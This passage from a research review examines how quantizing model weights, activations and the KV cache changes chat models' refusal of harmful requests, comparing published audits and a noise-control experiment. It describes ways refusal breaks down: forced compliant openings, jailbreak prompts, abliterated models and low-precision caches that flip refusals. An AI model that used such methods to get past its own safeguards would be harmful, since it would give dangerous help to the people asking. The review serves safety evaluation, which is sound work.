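The GGUF builds preserved refusal far better than AWQ or GPTQ at similar sizes. Judged refusal rates changed by at most 2.7 points in the Q4_K_M builds and 2.6 points in the 8-bit Q8_0 builds. Keyword counts again wrongly suggested a loss of refusals. On Llama-3.2-3B, the keyword-based rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% at Q4_K_M, while the judge found that the model refused every request at both precisions. Q4_K_M uses slightly more bits per weight than AWQ or GPTQ, but this cannot be the main reason for the difference, because Q3_K_S uses fewer (about 3.5 against roughly 4)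 and its largest change in judged refusal was an increase of 8.2 points.

### Why the quality scores are weak evidence

The refusal losses in the table are well supported for several builds, but the evidence that quantization left ability intact is poor. BERTScore compares the words of a reply with those of a reference text and gives credit for words of similar meaning. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that the two texts share in the same order. The coherence score compares numerical representations of whole sentences. All three reward resemblance, so they can give a high score to a wrong answer in the expected style and a low score to a correct answer of unusual length.

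Some quality scores rose by amounts that better ability cannot explain. Under GPTQ, Llama-3.2-1B gained 27.3 points on ROUGE-L. Rounding weights adds no knowledge, so the replies must have changed in some other way, perhaps in length or layout. The quality scores come from a separate set of ordinary tasks, such as summarization and writing code, where a model has little reason to refuse. This counts against the explanation in Banterhearts, which attributes the gain to compliance, arguing that a fluent answer to a harmful request scores higher than a short refusal. The gain is better treated as a sign that something unexpected happened to this build.

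Kadadekar also ran two tests with definite right answers, MMLU and ARC's school science questions, but left them out of the safety comparison. Stable accuracy on these would be better evidence that a model has kept its abilities, although Dutta and colleagues showed that many answers can change even when accuracy is stable.

The paper's other main result is that all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Chance would produce this pattern, because if quality and safety were unrelated, a given pairing would have the same sign in all six models only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). The result therefore supports the claim that quality does not predict safety, but does not show that the relation truly reverses between models.

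### An index based on how refusals begin

Kadadekar proposes a cheaper way to decide which builds need a full safety test. The damaged builds began their refusals with a stock opening less often than the originals did. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) combines changes in four features: the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening, the share with an opening that no other refusal has, the variety of openings overall, and the average length of a refusal. It is the weighted sum

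RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄,

where φ is the size of each change, rescaled so that the smallest in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals get larger weights.

At a cutoff of 0.10, the index classified 23 of the 45 quantized builds as low-risk, and none of the ten cases was among them. Recomputing the index's weights with each build left out in turn gave the same result. The best single feature, the share of unique openings, identified nine of the ten cases.

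The index is less useful than these figures suggest. Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff on the same builds, and says that both need recalibrating elsewhere. Computing the index also requires running harmful requests through both the original model and the build, which is most of the work of a direct test. The index is also somewhat circular, because rewording refusals both raises a build's index and lowers its keyword count.

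Inspecting the models' internals was less effective for detecting lost refusals. The refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even in the builds that lost the most refusals. A nearly unchanged refusal direction therefore does not guarantee that the model still refuses.

### Audits with smaller or mixed effects

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine chat models from six families. They compared full precision with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ at six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six language models judged about 2,000 replies from each of the 161 resulting configurations. In seven of the nine models, the attack success rate was no higher in the 4-bit build than at full precision. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model at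 full precision, whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature affected stability more than quantization did. At a temperature of 1, Prasad and Pal's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% among the vulnerable models, even though average attack success often changed only modestly. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. An operator who serves a 4-bit build at a high temperature therefore has more reason to worry about the temperature than the quantization, at least for models like these.

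Prasad and Pal conclude that ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. The SmolLM3 result fits the account of decision margins, since a model with weak safety training probably has more requests near the boundary between refusing and complying. But Kadadekar's audit contains a counterexample in Llama-3.2-1B, which refused every request at full precision, according to the judge, and still lost 37 points in its AWQ build. A lower attack success rate can also come from over-refusal.

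*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit by number of builds. It tested 66 quantized variants of four models on four safety benchmarks and found that no method was consistently the safest. In an earlier version of the study, which used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a method called QUIK did best at 4 bits on Llama but poorly on Mistral, while AWQ did best on Mistral but showed weaknesses on Llama. At 2 bits the losses were larger, especially for Llama.

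The later version added two methods that involve training, and models quantized with them tended to be less safe. The training may be the cause rather than the rounding, since Qi and colleagues showed that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo refusal at full precision.

### Rounded activations and the chat format

Most of the builds above round only the weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues studied seven techniques that approximate activations instead (*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities in Aligned LLMs*, USENIX Security 2025). Some round the activations, some set many of them to zero, and some replace the functions that produce them with simpler polynomials. Across ten models with safety training, the techniques consistently reduced safety but had little effect on usefulness.

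This result is more uniform than that of any audit of weights, and it is plausible because activations are harder to round than weights. The three kinds of approximation introduce different errors, so the overall result does not show how much safety a standard 8-bit server loses, but it does mean that a good result for 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations is not evidence that running both at low precision is safe.

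Another audit looked at the chat format. A chat model receives a conversation as one long text in which special markers separate the user's turns from its own. Someone who controls the software can write the first words of the model's turn, such as the start of a compliant answer. According to Kaya, *Quantization Breaks the Format* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested this on GGUF builds and found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. This is narrower than a test of ordinary refusal because it measures only whether a build can return to refusing after a compliant opening, which full-precision models already do poorly.

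### The same method in different audits

The two June audits disagree even though both tested 4-bit AWQ. The table collects AWQ results from several studies. Two rows come from *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), which used the English part of MultiJail, a set of harmful requests. Higher numbers mean safer behaviour for refusals and safe replies, but less safe behaviour for the other two measures.

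| Model | Study | Measure | Original | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Banterhearts | Judged refusal | 100.0% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Banterhearts | Judged refusal | 91.8% | 75.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Banterhearts | Judged refusal | 100.0% | 77.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Kaya | Jailbreaks fulfilled | 45.0% | 46.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prasad and Pal | Attack success | 18.5% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-7B | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* | Safe replies | 92.9% | 93.7% |
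| Llama-3.1-8B | *Preserving Fairness and Safety* | Safe replies | 83.3% | 80.6% |

Two audits tested AWQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B. The model's refusal rate fell by almost 23 points in one audit and did not measurably change in the other, so AWQ does not reliably reduce refusal in this model. The two builds came from different conversion tools and used different group sizes, and the audits used different prompts and serving software. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

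### Size, calibration text and faulty conversions

Model size explains part of the pattern. In Kadadekar's audit, the larger model had smaller keyword losses in both families that had two models. From the 1B to the 3B Llama-3.2, the losses fell from 62 to 23 points with AWQ and from 68 to 21 with GPTQ. From the 1.5B to the 7B Qwen2.5, they fell from 25 to 14 with AWQ and from 48 to 19 with GPTQ. Balaji and colleagues also found a large loss in a small reasoning model that they had trained for safety. With 512 tokens of reasoning, a 4-bit GPTQ build gave safe replies to 10% of jailbreak prompts, down from 40%, while 8-bit builds lost only 3% to 7%. The test had just 60 prompts, so the 4-bit loss amounts to about 18 replies. Size cannot be the only factor, however, because even the 1B Llama kept refusing at Q4_K_M.

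These comparisons do not rule out calibration text as a possible cause. AWQ and GPTQ both depend on it, and general text may contain few refusals to preserve. Lian and colleagues found that changing this text could more than double a 3-bit build's accuracy on reasoning tests, so an effect on refusal would not be surprising. Kadadekar used the default settings of one tool for each method, so the effects of the text and the method cannot be separated. *Q-resafe* (2025), however, varies the dataset in its safety tests.

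Faulty conversion is a more serious possibility, because it has happened in similar studies. In Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, the average probability of each token in ordinary replies fell by a factor of about 11,000, although the same tool produced a sound build of Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya excluded the broken build, but an audit without a check on ordinary text might have reported its behaviour as a safety result. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety*, a SmoothQuant build of Gemma-7B gave invalid replies to 99.8% of requests. Counting harmful answers would make this build look almost perfectly safe, while counting refusals would suggest that it had almost stopped refusing.

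Some of Kadadekar's builds look suspicious in this light. After GPTQ, Phi-2's most common opening changed from an apology to "answer 1 research and identify", which reads like the continuation of a worksheet. BERTScore fell by about 13 points in both 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so their lost refusals were part of more general damage.

The comparison also changes the software whenever it changes the quantization method. According to Banterhearts, the GGUF builds ran in Ollama, a program for running models locally, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Hugging Face's transformers library. The matrix has no 16-bit build in transformers to separate the two effects. Blagojevich and Sunderland's measurements suggest that numerical differences between programs are far too small to matter here. A difference in how each program inserts the chat markers could matter a great deal, because a model that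 does not recognize the start of its own turn may simply continue the text. Banterhearts reports using the same prompt templates throughout, which makes this less likely. But all 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds lost refusals, which suggests a shared cause, and 16-bit runs in transformers would show whether that cause is the software.

### Prompts, judges and the missing noise baseline

An audit with easy prompts can miss small losses in refusal that harder prompts would detect. Two of Kadadekar's original Llama models refused every request, according to the judge, so their quantized builds could only match them or do worse. The original Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts, so a quantized build could refuse either more or fewer of them. Kaya's set also contains many more requests near the boundary between refusal and compliance.

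Kharinaev and colleagues checked whether safety tests can detect a loss of refusal. Alongside the quantized builds, they tested an "abliterated" Llama, a copy with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed. A good refusal test should score this copy far below the original. The copy's score dropped much more on their own set of 1,067 open-ended questions than on an existing set, XSafety, and their set also separated the quantization methods more clearly. A multiple-choice safety test failed to distinguish the copy from the original, so the 4-bit builds' slightly better average score than full precision on that test is almost no evidence that they still refuse.

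Judge models also introduce errors. When Kaya compared a model's labels with human ones, they agreed on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on which chat model had written them. For one chat model, the judge found harmful content in 21.1% of replies, while humans found it in 38.3%. Most of these disagreements involved replies that had begun to comply when they reached the length limit. Such errors distort the comparison less if they affect the original and the quantized build equally, but a build that writes longer preambles will reach the limit more often. Prasad and Pal's panel of six judges reduces the effect of any one model's errors, but not of errors that all six share.

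Many labels change without any loss of safety. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested 876 harmful prompts on unquantized models with different seeds and temperatures. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate at which decisions flipped rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Even in 8-bit builds, which Kaya used as a noise baseline, 3.0% to 10.1% of replies changed label under greedy decoding, but the overall rates of harmful output moved by no more than 1.2 points, and no shift was statistically significant.

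Noise on this scale is too small to explain the 20- to 40-point judged losses in Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds, but it matters for the smaller losses. Banterhearts gives 18.3 points as the smallest change in refusal its tests could reliably detect, and five of the ten cases fall below that even on the keyword count. The AWQ, GPTQ and FP8 builds of Gemma-7B each changed the share of safe replies by less than one point, well within the original model's standard deviation of 1.5.

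Some of the disagreement would remain even with better prompts and judges. Each build has its own pattern of rounding errors, and Kaya's comparison with random errors of the same size suggests that this pattern, more than the number of bits, determines whether refusals rise or fall. Two careful audits of the same model can therefore reach opposite results if they test different 4-bit builds.

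## An experiment separating rounding error from random noise

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes almost every weight slightly, as would adding random noise of the same size. If any change that large made a model refuse less, the cause would be the model's fragility and would have little to do with quantization itself. Kaya tested this in November 2026 by comparing 4-bit builds with copies whose weights differ from the original by the same amount but in other patterns.

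*What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already made such a comparison for general ability. BLOOM models did about as well with weights and activations rounded to 8 bits as with artificial noise of equal size, but LLaMA models did much worse with the noise than with rounding. The size of an error alone therefore doesn't determine how much ability a model loses. The same comparison for refusal could also help explain why audits disagree.

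### The models, prompts and labels

The study covers three chat models small enough for a laptop: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit build uses plain round-to-nearest in groups of 64 weights, which is the default in mlx-lm, a conversion tool for Apple computers. Every comparison is paired, meaning the original model and the build receive the same prompts, and the result is the difference between their rates.

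The experiment has two settings. In the forced start, the model receives one of 562 harmful requests along with the first words of a compliant reply. Whether it continues that reply measures how easily refusal can be bypassed. In the free start, the model receives one of 400 jailbreak prompts and begins the reply itself. Kaya had first seen an effect on 200 other jailbreak prompts and set these 400 aside to test it.

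A language model judged every reply, and Kaya also labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand without seeing which build had produced them. The main tests and decision rules were fixed before the relevant data were generated. However, the plan was stored in a private repository rather than a public registry, so readers cannot verify its dates.

The 8-bit builds provide the noise baseline. Running the same 16-bit weights twice gave identical text, but the 8-bit builds reproduced only 7% to 35% of the 16-bit model's forced-start replies word for word. The 8-bit builds changed up to a tenth of the judge's labels without significantly shifting the overall rates. The 4-bit builds changed roughly twice as many labels, between 8.0% and 18.5%.

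### Two shifts in opposite directions

The table shows the change in each 4-bit build's compliance rate, in percentage points, as scored by the judge. Only Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start change and Llama's free-start change are statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

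With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits, as scored by the judge. The human labels show a much larger increase of 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4), partly because the judge undercounted harm in replies cut off at the length limit.

The sampling also makes the larger figure imprecise. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies that the judge rated differently. In 34, only the 4-bit model's reply was harmful, and in 9, only the original model's was. That net difference of 25 amounts to 4.4 points out of 562 requests. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs that the judge rated the same. Twenty-five of these represent 393 requests, so a single pair can move the estimate by 2.8 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, but its size is much less certain. A third measure, the safety classifier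 Llama Guard, also showed an increase (11.0 points). Agreement between the judge and the human labels fell below the planned threshold in two of the three models. The plan required another 100 labelled pairs in that case, but Kaya did not add them.

Llama-3.2-3B changed in the other direction, fulfilling 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. On 54 prompts only the full-precision model complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit build did. The 8-bit build showed no clear change (−1.3 points).

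This does not make the 4-bit Llama safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2% instead of 9.5%). Its refusals of ordinary safe requests hardly changed. The increase in over-refusal is weaker evidence than the main result, since the comparison was not registered and the outcome changed on only 22 of the 210 prompts. Still, the model seems to refuse more jailbreak-style requests, whether or not they are harmful.

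The held-out prompts were useful for checking Qwen3-4B's result. The model's 4-bit build complied 10.0 points more often on the first 200 prompts, but only 3.8 points more often on the 400 new ones, and the smaller increase was no longer significant after correction. A small effect may still exist, because the same build also complied 3.8 points more often on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, and refused the harmless jailbreak-style requests 8.6 points less often.

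A general loss of ability does not explain these shifts well. Kaya measured how well each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted them less well than the default 4-bit build, but its forced-start behaviour hardly changed (−0.7 points). Llama lost the least predictive accuracy of the three models at 4 bits but had the largest free-start shift. The study ran no task benchmark, so another measure of ability might explain the shifts better.

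### Building other errors of the same size

For a weight matrix W, the rounding error is

E = dequantize(Q(W)) − W,

where Q rounds the weights and dequantizing restores them to ordinary numbers. The restored matrix is therefore W + E. Kaya made the control copies by changing E and adding the result to the original weights at 16 bits. The four weights from the INT4 example earlier show what each control does.

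| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Rounding error, E | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Rounded, W + E | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Reversed error, W − E | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| Half error, W + ½E | 0.01 | −0.105 | 0.085 | 0.70 |
| Double error, W + 2E | −0.02 | −0.09 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| One shuffle of E | 0.05 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
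| One Gaussian draw | 0.037 | −0.138 | 0.076 | 0.683 |

The shuffled control keeps the same error values but assigns them to different weights. The study shuffles within each group of 64 weights, so a group with large errors still has large errors afterwards. The Gaussian control replaces the errors with normally distributed noise that matches only their total size in each row of the matrix. The reversed control keeps the size of each weight's error and flips its sign.

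W + E also serves as a check on the method, because it should behave like the real 4-bit build despite being stored at 16 bits. On the first 150 prompts, the W + E copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 0.7 points and the real build by 4.7, a difference within the noise. On the full set, the copy came within 1.4 points of the real build for Qwen2.5-3B and within 0.5 points for Llama.

### What happened to refusal

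Kaya ran the full set of controls only in the two cases where a shift had appeared. The table shows the percentage-point change in compliance relative to the original.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| W + E at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffles | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
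| Three Gaussian draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Random controls that changed the weights by the same amount raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by an average of 0.4 points, and the real build exceeded that average by 5.8 points. For Llama, the random controls averaged −1.1 points, and the real build was 9.1 points below that. Under the rule chosen in advance, both shifts count as specific to the rounding error.

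A first-order approximation explains the whole pattern. Let g hold the sensitivity of the compliance rate to each weight. For a small error scaled by a factor a,

change in compliance ≈ a (g · E).

The dot product g · E is positive for some errors and negative for others, so it averages close to zero over random errors but has one fixed value for a particular rounding error. Reversing that error should reverse the change, and doubling it should double the change. The measurements roughly follow this pattern. Across the scaled versions, the fitted slope was +4.6 points per unit of error for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama.

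The fit is not perfect, particularly for Llama, where the real error lowered compliance by 10.3 points but the reversed error raised it by only 3.7. The average of the two changes, −3.3 points, does not depend on the sign of the error, so up to a third of Llama's shift may be a general response to disturbance. The reversed errors are also weak evidence by themselves because neither result differs significantly from the original model, though both differ clearly from the real build.

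Random noise can change refusal in individual copies even though the average change is near zero. Three of Llama's six random copies shifted significantly, two towards refusal and one towards compliance. The six results have a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the real build is less than two standard deviations from their mean. For Qwen2.5-3B, the distance is nearly three. The study's intervals account for variation across prompts but not across random draws, so they are too narrow for a comparison based on six draws. The results cautiously suggest that the direction of each shift depends on the exact pattern of the error, but they do not show that rounding patterns are worse for refusal than random ones.

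Llama averaged −4.8 points with shuffled errors and +2.5 with Gaussian errors. This may be because shuffling keeps the large errors in the same groups of weights as real rounding does, while Gaussian noise spreads them along each row. With three draws of each kind, the difference could also be due to chance. *Bits or permutations?* also found that accuracy varied between draws. Two noise draws of equal size left its 0.6-billion-parameter model with 38.6% and 33.4% accuracy, one above and one below the 35.1% from 4-bit rounding, so comparing rounding with either draw alone would have been misleading.

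*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) provides independent evidence that the pattern of the error matters. Masud and Shefa fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that it often named the panda as its favourite animal. One 4-bit method, HQQ, strengthened this preference to about 1.3 times its original level, while another, NF4, weakened it to about 0.3 times, although the sizes of their errors differed by only 4%. Shuffling the HQQ error in four different ways produced preferences from 0.22 to 1.58 times the original strength. Reversing the error turned the increase into a small decrease, as in Kaya's experiment. An animal preference is very different from refusal, but the result comes from a larger model and a different quantization method.

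### Half the error, with almost no change in likelihood

The half-error copy of Llama probably gave the most important result for anyone who checks builds by their perplexity. Its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts was 5.8 percentage points lower than the original's, more than half the effect of the full error. Yet its loss on the original's harmless replies rose by only 0.005 per token, a 0.5% increase in perplexity, compared with about 4% for the full error.

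The difference may arise because likelihood and compliance respond differently to error. A model is already close to the best predictor of its own replies, so any small change to the weights makes its predictions slightly worse, and the loss in likelihood grows roughly with the square of the error. Halving the error should therefore cut that loss to about a quarter. Compliance has no such optimum at the original weights and can shift in proportion to the error, so halving the error should halve the shift. In Llama, half the error produced 56% of the shift in compliance and 13% of the loss in likelihood. In Qwen2.5-3B, the corresponding compliance shift of 2.7 points was not significant, and no real quantizer produces the half-error copy used in this test.

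Real quantization methods at similar bit widths also gave different results. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's forced-start compliance by 4.8 points but barely changed Llama's free-start compliance (+1.0), which GPTQ lowered by 5.2 points. The Q4_K_M builds did not significantly change either model's compliance compared with 16-bit copies run in the same program. The extra bits in Q4_K_M cannot explain the lack of a significant change in Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm build with the same 5 bits per weight raised its compliance by 4.1 points.

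The MXFP4 result in Llama fits this account less well. The MXFP4 error is nearly orthogonal to the default build's error, with a median cosine similarity of 0.07 per matrix, yet it lowered compliance even more, by 16.0 points. Two unrelated errors can have the same effect by chance, but the result could also reflect the general response that the reversed-error test suggested.

### Why the refusal direction did not predict the change

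Kaya also looked for the shift in the models' activations. The dot product x · r measures how far an activation x lies towards refusal, where r is the refusal direction of the 16-bit model and x is taken at the point where the reply begins, or continues after a forced start. A build that complies more should have a lower x · r.

The average projection did not reliably track compliance. Some results in Qwen2.5-3B's forced start seemed to fit, as the real error lowered the projection by 0.80, half the error lowered it by 0.36, and the reversed error raised it by 0.13. But a Gaussian copy lowered it by 0.66 and the MXFP4 build by 0.61, and neither became clearly more compliant. In the free start, the default 4-bit build lowered the projection by 1.42 with no significant change in behaviour. Across 15 builds, the correlation between projection and compliance had the expected sign but was not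 significant (−0.44, p = 0.10).

Llama's projection rose by 0.13 at 4 bits, as predicted for a model that refuses more. The correlation across 14 builds was barely significant (−0.54, p = 0.047). Compliance fell most in the double-error copy, but its projection moved in the direction that should mean more compliance.

An average projection does not show how close each prompt is to the boundary between refusing and complying. If most prompts are far from that boundary, the average can shift a lot without changing many replies, while a small shift among borderline prompts can change the refusal rate. The projection covers only part of what governs refusal, since Joad and colleagues found that some kinds of refusal survive the removal of the safety direction. It is also measured at one point in the reply, so it misses changes in later tokens.

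Quantization may also rotate the refusal direction, so that a projection onto the old direction misses part of the change. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) measured this in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At 4 bits, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.965 with the original, an angle of about 15 degrees. Two estimates from the 4-bit model, each using a separate half of the prompts, had a higher similarity of 0.980, so sampling error does not account for the rotation. There was no detectable rotation at 8 bits. A 15-degree rotation reduces a vector's length along the old direction by only about 3.5%, so it is unlikely to be the main reason for Kaya's mismatch. These results do make Kadadekar's similarities above 0.97 hard to interpret without knowing how much two estimates from the same model would differ.

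### Small models and greedy replies

All three models have 3 to 4 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether larger models would shift as much. Larger models often lose less ability at 4 bits, but ability predicted refusal poorly even among these three. The two cases with full controls were also chosen because they had shown a shift. Across all six combinations of model and setting, the default 4-bit builds changed compliance by an average of −0.7 points, about what one would expect if each rounding error pushed refusal in an arbitrary direction.

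The labels leave more uncertainty about the size of the effects than about their direction. Only the main forced-start test has human labels, all from one person who saw the two replies in each pair side by side. The judge is itself a 4-bit model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B. Llama Guard provides a partial check on Llama's free-start result. It classifies whether a reply is unsafe, not whether it does what the prompt asked, and with it the measured drop was 7.2 points.

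The main experiments used greedy decoding with one reply per prompt, whereas chat services often sample. When Kaya sampled forced-start replies, the labels from two runs of the same 16-bit Llama differed on 18.9% of prompts, and those from a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run differed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%. Across three runs of each version, Qwen2.5-3B's labels varied more from run to run at 4 bits than at 16, while the variation in Llama's labels did not measurably change.

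## Refusal when the KV cache is quantized

The builds in Kaya's experiment and in most of the audits had altered weights. A server can also keep the weights at 16 bits and round only the KV cache, often by changing a single setting, so the model file still matches the one its developer tested. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues reported how this affects refusal in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Their 1,894 prompts include 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set, 320 from HarmBench, and 63 prompts of their own. The rest come from XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe prompts, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

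Most of the experiments simulate a low-precision cache by rounding each key and value as the model produces it, then converting it back to a 16-bit number before computing attention. Each token has its own scale and offset. In a check with real low-precision storage, Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern, losing 1 of 19 refusals at 8-bit integer precision and all 19 at 4-bit. The models used greedy decoding. The WildGuard classifier labelled each reply as refusal or compliance, and it agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 200 replies.

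### Different models fail at different precisions

The study's main measure, ConditionalFlip, is the share of full-precision refusals that become compliance:

ConditionalFlip = (requests the model refuses at 16 bits but answers with the rounded cache) / (requests it refuses at 16 bits).

The table gives this share on AdvBench for nine of the models.

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
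| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3.2% | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 1.3% | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.6% | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

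Refusal fails in every model at 2 bits, but the precision at which it begins to fail varies a lot. Qwen2.5-7B begins to fail at 6 bits, where it answered 5 of the 18 plainly harmful requests it had refused at full precision. At 5 bits it answered 15. Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size, does not fail until 2 bits.

The two models' flipped replies also start to differ from the originals at different points. All 465 of Qwen2.5-7B's flipped replies at 4 bits differ at the first token. Only 4 of Mistral-7B's 50 do, and another 37 first differ between the second and tenth tokens. Both patterns fit Qi and colleagues' finding that the opening of a reply largely determines whether the model refuses.

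Servers more often use an 8-bit floating-point cache than a 4-bit integer one, so Xu and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM on 100 AdvBench requests. With a 16-bit cache, the model refused 99. With FP8 e5m2, it answered 30 of those 99 (30.3%), and with the more precise e4m3, it answered 7 (7.1%, 95% interval 3.5% to 13.9%). Xu and colleagues describe the e5m2 result as roughly 150 times worse than the result with simulated 8-bit integers.

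The size of Qwen's keys probably explains why two 8-bit formats can differ so much. Near 300, adjacent values are 64 apart in e5m2 and 32 apart in e4m3. An 8-bit integer grid from −300 to 300 has steps of only about 2.4, so it preserves small differences between keys.

### How an outlier channel can damage refusal

The explanation that Xu and colleagues propose starts with perplexity, which depends on all the dimensions of an activation, whereas refusal may depend on only a few. Let α be the average energy (squared size) per dimension in the part that carries refusal, divided by the average over all dimensions. If rounding adds equal noise everywhere, then

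signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α × signal-to-noise ratio overall.

With α = 0.01, noise that is negligible overall is 100 times larger relative to the refusal signal. This happens because the refusal dimensions carry less energy than average. If they carried average energy, α would be 1 and refusal would be no more fragile than anything else, even with so few dimensions. The abstract's figure that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable depends on an assumed α between 0.001 and 0.01, chosen because it would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal. The study does not measure α directly.

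The next part of the argument concerns the rounding grid. Suppose one grid serves a whole layer, and let R be the range of the widest channel. With b bits, the grid has 2^b − 1 steps, so

step = R / (2^b − 1), and mean squared error ≈ step² / 12.

Every channel gets this error, however narrow its own range. If channel c had its own grid, its range R_c would replace R in both formulas. Dividing the error with separate grids by the error with a shared one cancels the 12 and the number of steps. Averaged over the set S of channels that carry refusal, the fraction of the error that separate grids remove is

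PCR_MSE = 1 − mean(R_S²) / R².

PCR stands for Per-Channel Reduction, and MSE for mean squared error. If an outlier channel has a range of 10 and a refusal channel has a range of 1, a shared 4-bit grid has steps of 10/15, or 0.67, so the refusal channel spans only 1.5 steps and loses most of its variation. On its own grid it would span 15 steps. The formula gives 1 − 1²/10² = 0.99, so a separate grid removes 99% of the squared error. If the refusal channel had a range of 9, the formula would give only 0.19, because the shared grid already suits it fairly well.

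The error formula assumes that each channel spans many quantization steps, so it is least accurate for narrow channels, which matter most here. But the conclusion that a narrow channel benefits from its own scale doesn't depend on the exact size of the error.

Some measurements support this account. Outlier channels are mainly a problem in keys, and rounding only the keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, while rounding only the values flipped 0.6%. Xu and colleagues also found that the rounding error along the refusal direction, measured in each model's most sensitive layer, was 8.2 times as large in Qwen2.5-7B as in Mistral-7B. Most of that difference comes from the total error, which was 4.5 times as large in Qwen. The share along the refusal direction was less than twice as large (5.7% against 3.1%), so the damage in Qwen is mostly not specific to refusal.

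### The diagnostic and the three failure types

Nobody knows in advance which channels carry refusal, so the practical version of PCR counts flips instead of squared errors:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with a scale per channel) / (flip rate with one shared scale).

The test begins by rounding one layer at a time, keeping the others at 16 bits, to find the layer whose rounding flips the most refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, this is the first layer, layer 0. Rounding it alone to 3 bits flipped 33 of 48 refusals with a shared scale and 15 with a separate scale for each channel, so PCR is 1 − 15/33, or 54.5%. The layer scan needs at least 50 prompts. The paper calls PCR a 20-prompt diagnostic because the comparison of scales needs 20. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one graphics card.

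Xu and colleagues use the results to sort failures into three types:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on ordinary channels that share a grid with an outlier. PCR is high, and the repair is a separate scale for each group of 64 channels.
- In "outlier-as-safety", the outlier channels themselves carry refusal. PCR is low, finer scales help little, and the repair is to keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.
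- In "multi-layer dilution", many layers each contribute some of the damage, so repairing one of them is not enough. The protocol combines 16-bit layers with group scales.

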